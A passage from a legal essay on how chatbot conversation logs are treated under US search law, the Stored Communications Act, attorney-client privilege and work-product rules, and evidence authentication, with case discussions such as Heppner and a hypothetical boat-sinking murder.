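Courts have not settled whether the Constitution requires a warrant for a log held by a company. The uncertainty comes from the third-party doctrine, the rule that people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a business. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his checks and deposit slips because he had voluntarily given them to the bank. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a man had dialed. Taken literally, the doctrine would leave almost every chat log unprotected, because a user has to send the company a prompt to get an answer from its chatbot.

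The Court set a limit in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained, without a warrant, records of the cell towers that Timothy Carpenter's phone connected to. The Court ruled that this was a search. It reasoned that the records revealed far more about a person than checks or dialed numbers do. It also reasoned that people don't really choose to share their location with a phone company, because a phone is indispensable in modern life and creates the records automatically. The Court called its decision narrow.

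The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026. A man had robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000, and police had no suspect. They got a "geofence" warrant, which ordered Google to supply location data for every phone within 150 meters of the credit union around the time of the robbery. Google produced anonymous data for 19 users. Officers narrowed these to nine and then to three, and Google named those three, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that Chatrie had given up his privacy by turning on Location History, an optional feature.

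Justice Elena Kagan rejected that argument. She wrote that nearly everything people do on a smartphone requires them to opt in to something, and that they don't surrender their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do." The Court held that obtaining the data was a search, even though the data covered only two hours. It didn't decide whether the warrant was valid, and sent that question back to the appeals court. Chatrie may still lose, because the trial judge found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the data anyway under the good-faith exception.

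The ruling is about location data, but one passage could easily apply to chat logs. Kagan described Location History as a personal journal and compared it to "emails, documents, photographs, or calendars," which a user reasonably regards as his own even when Google stores them. A chat log fits that description better than a list of coordinates, because the user wrote much of it and can reread it. EFF, a digital rights group, likewise argues that a question to a chatbot deserves the same protection as a letter or an email.

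In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to get the contents of emails from a provider. Suarez and Mieczkowski, who write for defense lawyers, think a challenge to the seizure of a chat log should rest mainly on *Warshak*, because that case concerned what people had written.

*A surprisingly hopeful sign for privacy rights from the Supreme Court* (Crockford, 2026) acknowledges, however, that Kagan's remark about emails and documents doesn't bind lower courts because it was not necessary to the decision. Crockford counts six justices behind the remark, but only five signed the opinion. The sixth, Neil Gorsuch, agreed with the result but would have asked whether the records counted as Chatrie's own "papers" or "effects." That approach might suit a chat log well. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Justice Samuel Alito,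 in dissent, thought Chatrie had no expectation of privacy.

The Pennsylvania Supreme Court decided in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches, according to the lawyer William Fallon. Colorado's highest court had reached the opposite conclusion in 2023, but under the state's constitution.

The hardest argument to answer against protecting chat logs is that the chatbot company itself receives the user's words. An email provider carries a message to somebody else, as the post office does, but a chatbot company processes the prompt in order to reply, which is closer to a bank handling a customer's check. Kagan wrote that Chatrie had not truly shared his data "in the normal sense of wanting a third party to see or use it." A chatbot user does want the company's software to use his prompt, though he probably doesn't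 want its employees to see it. Chat logs should get protection if judges think that giving words to a machine is different from telling the people who run it. That seems the better view after *Chatrie*, but the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) found no federal ruling on the question, and *Chatrie* did not resolve it.

Whether the Fourth Amendment protects AI conversation logs matters even though investigators usually get warrants. Without that protection, a less cautious company could hand over logs in response to a subpoena, which no judge has to approve. The user would also have no Fourth Amendment ground for asking a court to exclude the logs.

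### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when certain online services may disclose what their users write, and sets out what the government must do to obtain it. The act covers two kinds of service. An *electronic communication service*, such as an email provider, lets people send and receive messages. A *remote computing service*, such as a cloud storage company, provides storage or data processing to the public.

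The act's text requires a warrant for messages that an electronic communication service has stored for 180 days or less. For older messages, and for content at a remote computing service, the government can use a subpoena or a lesser court order if it notifies the user. *Warshak* held that obtaining emails this way, without a warrant, was unconstitutional, and large technology companies now generally insist on a warrant for any content. A subpoena is still enough for basic account details such as a name or an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

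A chatbot doesn't fit neatly into either category. It exchanges messages with the user, but there may be no other person in the conversation. Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, two specialists in surveillance law, argue that a prompt still counts as a communication. Pfefferkorn agrees, and adds that courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website's server as electronic communications for more than twenty years. But a company that receives electronic communications does not necessarily provide a communication service. In 2005, a federal court held that the airline JetBlue did not become a communication service by letting customers book flights online.

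The second category looks more promising, since a chatbot company does process data for the public. But the act protects content at a remote computing service only if the provider has no authority to access it for anything other than storage or processing. A company whose terms let it train new models on users' conversations arguably has that authority.

The government seems to assume that the act applies. In an affidavit for a warrant to OpenAI, a federal agent cited the provisions for both kinds of service without choosing between them. Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied the paragraph from his usual template, so the affidavit is weak evidence that the government has a considered position.

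If the act does cover chatbots, some defendants will have trouble getting logs that could help them. Suppose a man on trial for arson believes that his neighbor set the fire and told a chatbot about it. Prosecutors could seek a warrant for the neighbor's log. The defense can't get a warrant, and a subpoena to the company would probably fail. The act forbids a covered provider to disclose content unless an exception applies, and there is no exception for defense subpoenas. The highest court of the District of Columbia reached that conclusion in 2019, in a dispute between Facebook and a murder defendant.

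The man could subpoena the neighbor instead, but the neighbor might invoke the Fifth Amendment or might already have deleted the chat. He could also ask the prosecutors to get the log, but they could refuse. A ruling that chatbot companies fall outside the act would remove this obstacle, but it would also remove a legal protection for every other user.

### Warrants that start from a prompt

Investigators sometimes know what a person typed but not who he is. Homeland Security Investigations agents obtained the first known federal warrant to OpenAI for user data while trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. He had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and had shared some of his conversations, including one in which he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*.

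One warrant described an OpenAI user by a prompt he had written, its approximate date of April 18, 2025, and the replies he had received. His conversations had nothing to do with the crime under investigation, but the authorities could use them to identify his account. The warrant ordered OpenAI to supply his names, login details, IP addresses and session histories for that month. OpenAI sent back a spreadsheet, and the authorities arrested a suspect.

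A "reverse warrant" works backward from data to a suspect, and the usual complaint is that it exposes innocent people. The ChatGPT warrant was narrow. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn (2025) points out that it sought a single account and that the agents already had good reason to connect the account's owner to the sites. Many people might ask about Sherlock Holmes and Q, but hardly any two would receive the same long replies, because a chatbot's wording normally varies. The outputs therefore probably identified him better than his question did.

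A warrant for everyone who asked a chatbot how to make a pipe bomb would cover novelists, worried parents and chemistry students whom police had no particular reason to suspect. Google has already fought a similar demand over searches. In 2023 the Justice Department wanted the identities of hundreds of people who had looked up the Democratic and Republican party headquarters before someone planted pipe bombs there in January 2021. Google called the demand "grossly overbroad," according to Bloomberg Government's *Google's Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026).

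Courts disagree about reverse warrants. One federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that geofence warrants are general warrants, the open-ended kind that the Fourth Amendment was meant to abolish. The Supreme Court left the issue open in *Chatrie*. If judges allow reverse warrants for prompts, investigators will probably ask for many more, as they did with geofence warrants. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. It could no longer answer them after 2025, when it moved the location data from its servers to users' devices.

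OpenAI's current policy may block the broadest demands, because it requires requests to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue." But the policy is easier to change than a constitutional protection, and the Holmes warrant showed that OpenAI can find an account from the words in a conversation.

### Civil discovery

In a civil lawsuit, a party can request an opponent's chat log without showing probable cause, and the opponent has to hand it over if it is relevant and the request is proportionate to the case. A judge gets involved only if the two sides disagree. The opponent can object that the request is too broad or that the material is privileged, and can ask the court for an order limiting who sees it.

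A Michigan tire salesman lost control of his log because his own lawyer offered a search of his devices. His former employer sued him in 2025, alleging that he had solicited its customers after leaving for a rival. He denied having electronically signed a noncompete agreement. After several months of discovery, his lawyer volunteered the complete search to show that he had nothing to hide.

The search turned up a ChatGPT conversation from after the lawsuit began. In it, the salesman wrote that he had deleted a Yahoo email a year earlier and asked whether Yahoo could still retrieve it. He then asked whether that was so "even with a court ordered subpoena." The employer argued that he had tampered with evidence and that the chat undermined his story about the noncompete. In August 2026 the judge awarded the employer attorneys' fees for the extra work the salesman had caused, but had yet to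 set the amount. She found "compelling evidence" that he had intentionally held back information, and she let the case continue with more discovery.

The chat is good evidence that he was worried about what a court might find, but weaker evidence that he signed the noncompete, because he didn't say what was in the email. He also said he deleted the email a year before the chat, which may have been before there was a lawsuit. His follow-up question about subpoenas was the most damaging part, since someone who had merely lost an old email would have little reason to ask it.

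Getting a log from the AI company is harder. In *Assini v Hayward* (2026), a Long Island business dispute before the Supreme Court, Nassau County, the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts and outputs of John Recchio, a defendant representing himself. They wanted everything he had used to draft his court filings, and anything that mentioned them or the case. Judge Rhonda Fischer quashed the subpoena because she considered the material preparation for litigation. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the Texas Business Court had shielded a litigant's ChatGPT conversations on similar grounds the day before.

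Fischer didn't mention the Stored Communications Act, which also has no exception for civil subpoenas. If the Act covers OpenAI, it would have been a simpler reason to refuse. Most litigants will do better to demand the log from the user.

### Britain, the European Union and South Korea

British police can get into a locked phone more easily because they can order a suspect to give up the password, normally with a judge's permission. Refusing is a crime that carries up to two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency. Since 2022, an agreement with the United States has also let British authorities send orders for data directly to American companies in serious cases.

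The EU's e-evidence regulation, which took effect for most purposes in August 2026, lets a judge in one member state order a service provider in another to produce a user's content. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency, and the offense must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. A suspect's lawyer can also ask for such an order, so a defendant might find it easier to get a log in Europe. It isn't clear, however, that the regulation covers chatbots. It applies to services that let users communicate with each other, and to services that store or process data for users if storage is a "defining component."

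In South Korea, investigators need a warrant from a judge, and a suspect or his lawyer is entitled to be present while they select the relevant files from a seized device. The country's Supreme Court held in 2022 that a warrant for a device doesn't cover data on a remote server, such as data an app fetches, unless the warrant says so.

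## Whether privilege protects a conversation with a chatbot

Privilege can prevent police or an opposing party from using a chat log they obtained lawfully, even if the log is reliable and important evidence. American judges began deciding in 2026 whether privilege covers conversations with chatbots. Several protected the conversations of people who had used a chatbot to prepare a civil lawsuit, but the best-known ruling in a criminal case denied protection.

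### Attorney-client privilege and work product

Attorney-client privilege covers communications between a client and a lawyer that they intend to keep confidential, do keep confidential, and make in order to get or give legal advice. It protects the conversation but not the underlying facts. A man who tells his lawyer that he lit a fire can refuse to repeat what he said to her, but the matches don't become privileged because he mentioned them. A client normally loses the privilege if he shares the conversation with an outsider.

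Work product is material that someone prepares because they expect litigation, such as notes on a witness or a draft argument. It doesn't have to be a communication. An opponent can sometimes get the factual parts by showing a substantial need for them, though judges protect opinions and legal theories more strongly. Work-product protection is harder to lose than attorney-client privilege, because showing the material to an outsider generally doesn't forfeit it unless the outsider is an adversary or is likely to pass the material to one. This difference explains much of the apparent disagreement among the chatbot rulings.

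### *United States v. Heppner*

Bradley Heppner, the executive whose Claude conversations federal agents seized, had been chairman of GWG Holdings, which went bankrupt in 2022. In 2025 he received a grand jury subpoena and learned that he was the target of a fraud investigation. He already had lawyers when, on his own initiative, he used Claude to produce about 31 documents on what the government might charge and how he might respond. He later gave the documents to his lawyers, who claimed privilege. Prosecutors agreed not to read them until a judge ruled.

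Judge Jed Rakoff ruled for the government in *United States v. Heppner* at a hearing on February 10, 2026. A week later he gave his reasons, taking the three conditions in turn (Rakoff, 2026).

Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff thought this alone defeated the claim of attorney-client privilege. Some commentators had argued that typing into Claude is more like using an online word processor than talking to anyone, but he answered that using a word processor doesn't create a privilege either.

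Rakoff then found that the conversations were not confidential. Under its privacy policy, Anthropic collected prompts and outputs, used them for training, and could disclose data to third parties, including government regulators, even without a subpoena. Heppner had compared the conversations to notes that a client makes for a meeting with his lawyer. Such notes can be privileged, but in Rakoff's view Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his notes with an outsider.

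Rakoff called the question of purpose a closer one. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them. A prosecutor wrote in an email, quoted in EDRM's *A Practical Control Decision Rejects the Legal Right Standard* (2026), that Heppner would "input facts into AI" to prepare a response to his attorney. But the lawyers conceded that they had not told him to do it. Rakoff therefore asked whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and decided that he did not, because Claude disclaims giving any. The evidence was Claude's reply when prosecutors asked whether it could provide legal advice. This is the weakest step in the opinion, because a disclaimer that prosecutors obtained themselves shows little about what Heppner wanted, and many people seek legal advice from chatbots that tell them to see a lawyer.

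Rakoff wrote that the result might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude. Privilege can extend to an accountant or another professional who helps a lawyer advise a client, and Claude "might arguably" have filled that role. Rakoff didn't have to decide the point, and he didn't explain how a chat that a lawyer had requested would be confidential under the same privacy policy.

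Giving the reports to the lawyers afterward did not make them privileged. In a footnote, Rakoff added that if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had waived the privilege in that information. The footnote could matter more to ordinary clients than the main ruling, because someone who pastes his lawyer's email into a chatbot and asks for a simpler explanation might lose protection for the advice.

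The work-product claim failed because the federal appeals court for New York protects only material prepared "by or at the behest of counsel." Heppner's lawyers admitted that the reports had affected their strategy but did not reflect it when he wrote them. He also relied on a rule that lets a defendant withhold documents he made for his own defense when the two sides exchange evidence before trial, but it didn't help because agents had seized the documents under a warrant.

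On May 7, 2026, a jury convicted Heppner of securities fraud, wire fraud, conspiracy and making false statements to auditors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *US v. Heppner, 25 Cr. 503* (2025). In October, *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the court had postponed his sentencing without setting a new date. Heppner reportedly plans to appeal, which could bring the privilege ruling before a higher court.

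It is unclear whether the jury saw any of the Claude documents. Prosecutors had asked for a ruling before the two sides exchanged exhibits in March, according to PPC Land's *DOJ argues conversations with Claude AI aren't legally privileged*, so they were probably considering using the documents at trial. But Law360's *AI Docs Sent By Exec To Attys Not Privileged, Judge Says* reports that at the February hearing, defense lawyer Benjamin O'Neil warned that using them could turn his own firm into a witness, and Rakoff suggested that this would risk a mistrial. The documents would also have been hard to use as evidence of intent, because Heppner wrote them after the alleged fraud, and a man trying out possible defenses isn't necessarily describing what he was thinking years earlier.

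### *Warner v. Gilbarco* and later rulings

On the day of Rakoff's hearing, Anthony Patti, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan, protected a plaintiff's ChatGPT materials in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. She was representing herself in an employment discrimination suit against her former employer. The defendants demanded "all documents and information" about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit, as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*. She replied that ChatGPT was only a drafting tool and that they "cannot discover what I think," according to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*.

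Patti held that the materials were work product. The defendants argued that she had waived the protection by using ChatGPT. Patti answered that only disclosure to an adversary, or in a way likely to reach one, waives it, and that AI programs are "tools, not persons." He also thought the opposite rule would remove the protection from nearly everything people draft with modern software.

The two outcomes are compatible. Warner was acting as her own lawyer, so what she prepared was also prepared by counsel. The federal rule for civil cases covers what a party prepares for herself, while Rakoff applied a narrower standard from criminal cases. Patti did not decide whether attorney-client privilege applied. Rakoff found no work product, so he did not decide whether sharing material with an AI tool waives work-product protection. Some lawyers still describe a direct conflict over waiver, and Foley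 & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) presents *Heppner* as holding that such sharing does waive it.

Judges disagree about whether clients who have lawyers get protection for material they prepare on their own. In *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), a civil case, a magistrate judge in Rakoff's court protected material that a litigant had prepared without a lawyer's direction, but Rakoff declined to follow that decision. If other judges adopt his view in civil cases, a client with a lawyer could have less protection for her own notes than someone who can't afford one.

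The later civil rulings lean toward protection. In *Morgan v. V2X*, decided in March 2026, a federal court in Colorado shielded a self-represented man's AI-assisted analysis because an adversary was very unlikely to see it without legal process. An adversary would use legal process to get the analysis, just as it would to get papers from a desk drawer. The court did make him name the AI tool so that his opponent could check whether the opponent's confidential documents were safe.

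The Texas Business Court's ruling in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital* matters more for companies, because the party using ChatGPT had lawyers. Judge Grant Dorfman read the disputed conversations privately and applied a Texas rule that protects material prepared "by or for a party." He still ordered the company to hand over the pages that weren't work product, along with any evidence from the lawsuit that it had shared with ChatGPT. The next day, in the Long Island dispute over a subpoena to OpenAI, Judge Rhonda Fischer wrote that it is "entirely reasonable" to expect some privacy when using these tools, which is hard to reconcile with Rakoff's view of confidentiality.

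*When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) counts four decisions in favor of protection and calls *Heppner* the lone outlier. The count is fair, but all four decisions concern work product in civil lawsuits, so they would do little for most of the criminal suspects whose logs have become public. Ryan Schaefer, the Missouri student, for example, had no lawyer in the conversation, and asking ChatGPT how much trouble he was in is not much like preparing a case.

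Expert witnesses get less protection. *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (Twigger, 2026) describes a federal case in which an expert's team used AI prompts to choose the documents she reviewed, and nobody kept a complete record of the prompts. The judge held that the other side was entitled to examine the prompts because they were part of the basis for her opinions.

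### Whether the chatbot counts as an outsider

In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (2026), Curl and Kshirsagar agree that Heppner should have lost. They object that Rakoff discussed confidentiality after he had already found that Claude was not a lawyer, and that he treated a company's privacy policy as decisive on that question. Law firms that store privileged files with cloud companies under similar terms keep the privilege if they take reasonable care. In 2024 the appeals court above Rakoff held that Google's terms of service had not ended a user's reasonable expectation of privacy in his emails, although that case was about government searches.

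Curl and Kshirsagar also worry about clients with little money. A client who doesn't speak English can pay a human interpreter $50 to $150 an hour and keep the privilege, but under Rakoff's reasoning she might lose it by using an AI translator. They want judges to consider whether the client prepared the material for her lawyer, whether it reveals privileged conversations, and whether she took reasonable steps to keep it confidential.

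Their test is sensible, but Rakoff could not have avoided the confidentiality question as easily as they suggest. They think notes on a legal pad would probably have been unprotected too if the FBI had seized them before Heppner gave them to his lawyer. Yet in *United States v. DeFonte* (2006), the appeals court accepted that a client's outline of what he wants to discuss with his lawyer can be privileged. Rakoff treated that case as different because Heppner had gone to Claude first. He therefore had to decide whether using Claude was more like writing on paper or more like telling somebody.

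Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs a company that makes AI software for courts, think using Claude was like writing on paper. In *The Machine Isn't the Interlocutor* (2026), they accuse Rakoff of treating software as a person. A secret shared with a person is at risk because that person may testify, have to produce records, or decide to tell someone else. They argue that Claude can't receive a confidence or choose to betray one.

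*Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (Langan, Herrera and Nugent, 2026) defends the ruling. It points out that a chatbot composes new replies much as a conversational partner would, and that one with a memory feature can recall what a user typed in an earlier session. Anthropic may also train models on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, and researchers have extracted passages of training data from several models, including Claude, so an unusual secret could in theory turn up in a stranger's chat. The paper concedes that this risk may be tiny, and it seems too small to decide the issue, since email stays privileged even though hackers often break into accounts.

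Defenders of Rakoff's ruling could put more weight on the copy on Anthropic's servers, which a court can order the company to produce regardless of what its software can "receive." But a court can give an email provider the same order. The confidentiality requirement tests whether the client was trying to keep something private, and many people who type into a password-protected account believe they are, so the critics have the better argument on confidentiality. Langan and colleagues are right that Rakoff had little discretion on work product, because the appeals court had required counsel's involvement for more than twenty years and a trial judge has to follow that precedent.

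### What lawyers tell their clients

Three days after the hearing, McGuireWoods' *When AI Isn't Privileged* (2026) warned that public AI tools put privilege at significant risk, because the tools often lack confidentiality protections and people typically use them without a lawyer's direction. Firms across the country issued similar warnings. Lee and colleagues advise companies to keep confidential material in business versions of these tools, under contracts that bar the provider from training on the data or disclosing it.

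The National Law Review described *Heppner* as depending on the consumer privacy terms and the lack of direction from a lawyer, and suggested that changing either fact would change the analysis. That is optimistic, because even if a business contract solves the confidentiality problem, a client who uses the software on his own still hasn't communicated with a lawyer. It is safer for the lawyer to ask for the work, preferably in writing, and to choose the tool. Even then, the client would be relying on a remark that Rakoff hedged.

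Jonah Perlin, whom Curl and Kshirsagar quote, suggests that clients avoid these tools and hire lawyers who can use them more safely. This is good advice for people who have lawyers, but it doesn't help someone who turns to a chatbot because he has nobody else to ask.

### The proposal for an AI privilege

Sam Altman of OpenAI has urged lawmakers to create a privilege for conversations with AI, which he compares to conversations with doctors and lawyers. A legislature could do this by statute, and federal judges can develop new privileges case by case under Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, though they rarely do. The comparison with doctors is weaker in federal courts, which generally don't recognize a doctor-patient privilege, although most states have one.

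Psychotherapy is a better comparison. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court recognized a privilege for it, partly because patients would not speak frankly without one, so much of the evidence the privilege keeps from courts would otherwise never have existed. This reasoning currently doesn't transfer well to chatbots, because users already confide in them without a privilege, and creating one would keep a lot of existing evidence from courts. The case for a privilege would be stronger if stories about people like Heppner began to frighten users away from asking about an illness or suicidal thoughts.

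The law professor Ira Robbins opposes a privilege for chatbot conversations in *Against an AI Privilege* (2025), which Rakoff quotes. He argues that recognized privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship," such as one with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and can be disciplined for breaking them. A chatbot has no license. Licensing can't be essential, since the law also protects confidences between spouses, but a privilege for confidences shared with a nonhuman would be new. A legislature could answer part of Robbins's objection by requiring the company to meet duties of loyalty and confidentiality. Without those duties, the privilege would let users keep their conversations out of court but leave nobody answerable for the chatbot's advice.

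The user should hold the privilege, as a client or patient does, and his estate should hold it after his death. If the company held it, the company could use it to hide its chatbot's replies from a family suing over a suicide. The privilege would have to cover outputs as well as prompts, because a reply usually reveals the question. It is harder to decide which subjects the privilege should cover. Protecting every conversation would include recipes and plans for murder. Protecting only requests for legal, medical or psychological help would be closer to Altman's comparison, but people mix these subjects with everything else, and a judge might have to sort through thousands of messages.

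Any such privilege would almost certainly have an exception for crime. A client loses attorney-client privilege when he uses a lawyer's help to commit or conceal a crime or fraud, even if the lawyer suspects nothing. The same exception for chatbots would leave confessions to past crimes protected, but not requests for help with new ones. Prosecutors couldn't use Schaefer's admission that he had damaged the cars. In the Florida murder case, they could probably use the question Hisham Abugharbieh allegedly asked about putting a human in a garbage bag, if they could show that he was planning a killing when he asked it.

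The crime-fraud exception poses a serious problem because it depends on the user's purpose, which is often what prosecutors want the log to prove. *United States v. Zolin* (1989) offers a partial solution by letting a judge read disputed communications in private once there is good reason to think the exception applies. Judges seldom have to do this for conversations with lawyers, but they might have to do it for chatbot logs in every serious case.

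Besides confessions, the privilege would mainly protect what people write about their feelings, which can be some of the best evidence of their state of mind. A defendant could waive his own privilege and show the jury messages that helped him, but he couldn't waive anyone else's. A narrower reform, like Curl and Kshirsagar's test, would protect conversations a client has with a chatbot in order to consult a lawyer. Under it, Heppner would have had a much better argument, and the police could still have used Schaefer's chat.

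## Getting a log admitted: authenticity, hearsay and unfair prejudice

Even if no privilege protects a chat log, it has to satisfy the rules of evidence before a jury can see it. Federal courts apply the Federal Rules of Evidence, and most states have similar rules. A judge can admit some messages in a log and exclude others, or admit a message to prove one fact but not another.

In an invented case, Frank and Victor once owned a bicycle shop together. One Saturday in May, Victor's small boat sinks on a lake and he drowns. Divers find that the drain plug is missing, and Frank is charged with murder. Prosecutors have a six-message conversation from the Thursday before, on a chatbot account Frank shares with his wife, Joan.

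The first prompt is "Victor cheated me out of my half of the shop and I hate him," and the chatbot replies that the user seems to want Victor to suffer. The next prompt is "How long does a small boat float without its drain plug?" The chatbot answers that the boat could sink within an hour and that anyone aboard could drown. The final prompt is "I'm driving up to the lake on Saturday. I only want to talk to him." The chatbot recommends staying calm and, drawing on its memory feature, mentions that the user once slashed a former boss's tires.

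### Proving who typed the prompts

Under Rule 901, the party offering an item must authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence, calls this a low standard in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). A trial judge who doubts that an item is authentic can still leave the decision to the jury, whereas on most other questions of admissibility the judge must find the necessary facts more likely than not.

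Prosecutors in Frank's case have to show that the record is an accurate copy and that Frank typed the prompts. The AI company can help with the first. Rule 902 lets a written certificate replace a live witness for routine business records, records that an electronic process generates, and copies that an examiner has verified, usually with a hash (a short code, computed from a file, that changes if anyone alters the file). A certificate from the company can establish that the account received these words at these times from a particular IP address.

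The company that stores a chat log can't certify who typed the user's messages. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), a federal appeals court refused to accept Facebook's certificate as proof of who had written chats from an account under the name "Billy Button." The court upheld Browne's conviction because other evidence connected him to the chats, including his own testimony that the account was his.

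In Frank's case, the complaint about the shop points to him, because Joan never owned half of it. The drain-plug question has no such identifying detail, and Frank could claim that Joan typed it because she was thinking of buying a used dinghy. If both prompts came from Frank's locked phone within four minutes of each other, a jury could easily find that he wrote both. If the question came from a tablet in the kitchen, his explanation becomes plausible, though a judge would probably still let the jury decide.

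Timestamps help to separate two users if investigators read them correctly. Company records often use Coordinated Universal Time, which is four hours ahead of New York in May, so a message that Frank sent at 9 p.m. on Thursday would carry a Friday date. If investigators mistook that time for local time on the day of a death, a question asked before the death could appear to have been asked after it, and suggest concealment instead of planning. A timestamp on the chatbot's reply shows when the software produced it, but not whether anyone read it.

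Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate the product of a system by showing that the system "produces an accurate result." *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, discusses the criticism that this wording confuses authenticity with reliability. A chatbot's reply can be authentic even if it is wrong. If the chatbot told Frank that the boat would float for a week, its reply would be bad advice but an authentic part of the conversation. Prosecutors need to show that the company's system recorded the reply accurately, but they don't have to show that its advice was correct.

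### Edited prompts, abandoned branches and screenshots

Many chatbots let users edit an earlier prompt or ask for another reply. Either action starts a new branch of the conversation, and the screen normally shows one branch at a time. Suppose Frank first typed "How can I tell if Victor's drain plug is loose?" and edited the prompt a minute later. The earlier wording would suggest he was worried about Victor's safety, but a printout of the visible conversation would leave it out.

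Regenerated replies cause a similar problem in proving what Frank knew. The warning about drowning might have been the chatbot's second answer, after a first that said most small boats stay afloat for hours. Frank may have read both, or closed the app after the first and regenerated the reply on Sunday. A lawyer should ask the company whether its copy includes abandoned branches and gives a separate time for each reply. The lawyer should also ask whether the company still has any branches Frank deleted.

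A screenshot is a poorer record because it leaves out the branches and most of the account data. It is also easy to fake, since anyone can change the words on a web page in a browser before capturing the image. But a general complaint that screenshots are easy to fake won't help a defendant much. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let the defense demonstrate how to fake a text message. According to Furman, the court objected that the defense had not tried to connect the demonstration to Peterson's case. Frank would do better to show that a message in the screenshot is missing from the company's records.

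Furman's committee has drafted a possible Rule 901(c) for AI fabrications. A party claiming that generative AI had fabricated an item would have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If it did, the side offering the item would have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely than not authentic. The draft covers text as well as video, so it would apply to a chat log that an AI tool had invented, but not to one that someone had altered by hand. That distinction seems odd, since the two logs could look identical.

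The draft rule would not cover a genuine log, even though a chatbot wrote half of it. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, gave a similar answer about AI-generated images in child exploitation cases, which prosecutors present as AI-generated. The committee has so far held the draft back, partly because few judges have dealt with deepfake claims. Only 15 of the 931 federal trial judges who responded to a survey had done so.

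The chatbot's remark about slashed tires may be based on something Joan typed about herself, if the memory feature saved it on a shared account. The software may also have garbled a story about somebody else. To prove that Frank slashed the tires, prosecutors need the original prompt and some reason to think he wrote it.

### What examiners recover from a computer

Some people run AI models on their own computers, so no company has a copy of the conversation to certify. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) installed three programs used for this, Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, on clean virtual machines running Windows and Linux. He entered the same ten prompts into each program, shut the machines down and searched copies of their disks.

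LM Studio left by far the best record. Murtuza recovered every prompt and reply, with timestamps and the model's name, from files readable without special software. Each filename shows when the conversation began, to the millisecond. Uploaded documents may stay on the disk after the user deletes the chat.

Ollama kept all ten prompts in a plain text file but not the model's replies, and the file omits prompts that reach the model through another program. With llama.cpp, Murtuza could recover prompts included in the command that started the program, because the computer keeps a history of commands. Prompts typed into a running session were not in that history, and an examiner might find them only by copying the computer's working memory before someone switched the computer off.

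If Frank had used Ollama, police might find his question about the drain plug but not the warning that followed. They could prove he was curious about sinking boats, but would find it harder to prove he knew someone might drown. Running the same model again might produce a similar warning, but it wouldn't show what Frank saw on Thursday.

Even LM Studio's full history can differ from what the model received. The program puts the user's words into a template before passing them to the model. It shows the final text in a live stream, but doesn't save it unless the user tells it to. An examiner who testifies that a file contains "the conversation" should say which version he means.

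Murtuza's results are encouraging for investigators, but they come from an easy test of ten prompts on a clean machine. A real computer may hold years of data, several users' files and traces of attempted deletions. The study also doesn't measure what the ChatGPT app or other cloud services leave on a device. Murtuza suggests that a suspect's choice of program may indicate technical skill and awareness of forensic methods. The inference about skill is reasonable, but many programmers choose llama.cpp because it is fast and free.

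### The completeness rule

Prosecutors will usually want to show the jury excerpts from a log. Rule 106 limits how misleading those excerpts can be. If one side introduces part of a statement, the other can insist that the jury hear, at the same time, any other part or related statement that "in fairness ought to be considered."

Suppose prosecutors show the jury only the sentence "I'm driving up to the lake on Saturday." Frank can insist that they also show the next sentence, in which he says he only wants to talk. Before December 2023, some judges would have excluded that second sentence as hearsay when Frank offered it. An amendment now lets him complete the statement even if prosecutors object that the rest is hearsay.

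The rule also covers chatbot replies when a prompt makes little sense without them. If Frank had typed "OK, that's what I needed," the jury would have to see what the chatbot had just told him. The result is less certain if prosecutors offer only the complaint about the shop and the drain-plug question. Frank would argue that these messages on their own imply a plan to kill, and that the message about talking corrects that impression. Prosecutors would answer that his travel plans are a separate subject. Frank has the better argument, because the messages belong to one short conversation about one man.

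His argument gets weaker the further the other messages are from the excerpt the jury has seen. Rule 106 would not let him introduce a year of friendly remarks about Victor just because they are in the same account. With a log as large as the one in the Palisades case, the defense has to find the exchanges that change the meaning of the ones the jury has seen.

### The user's own words

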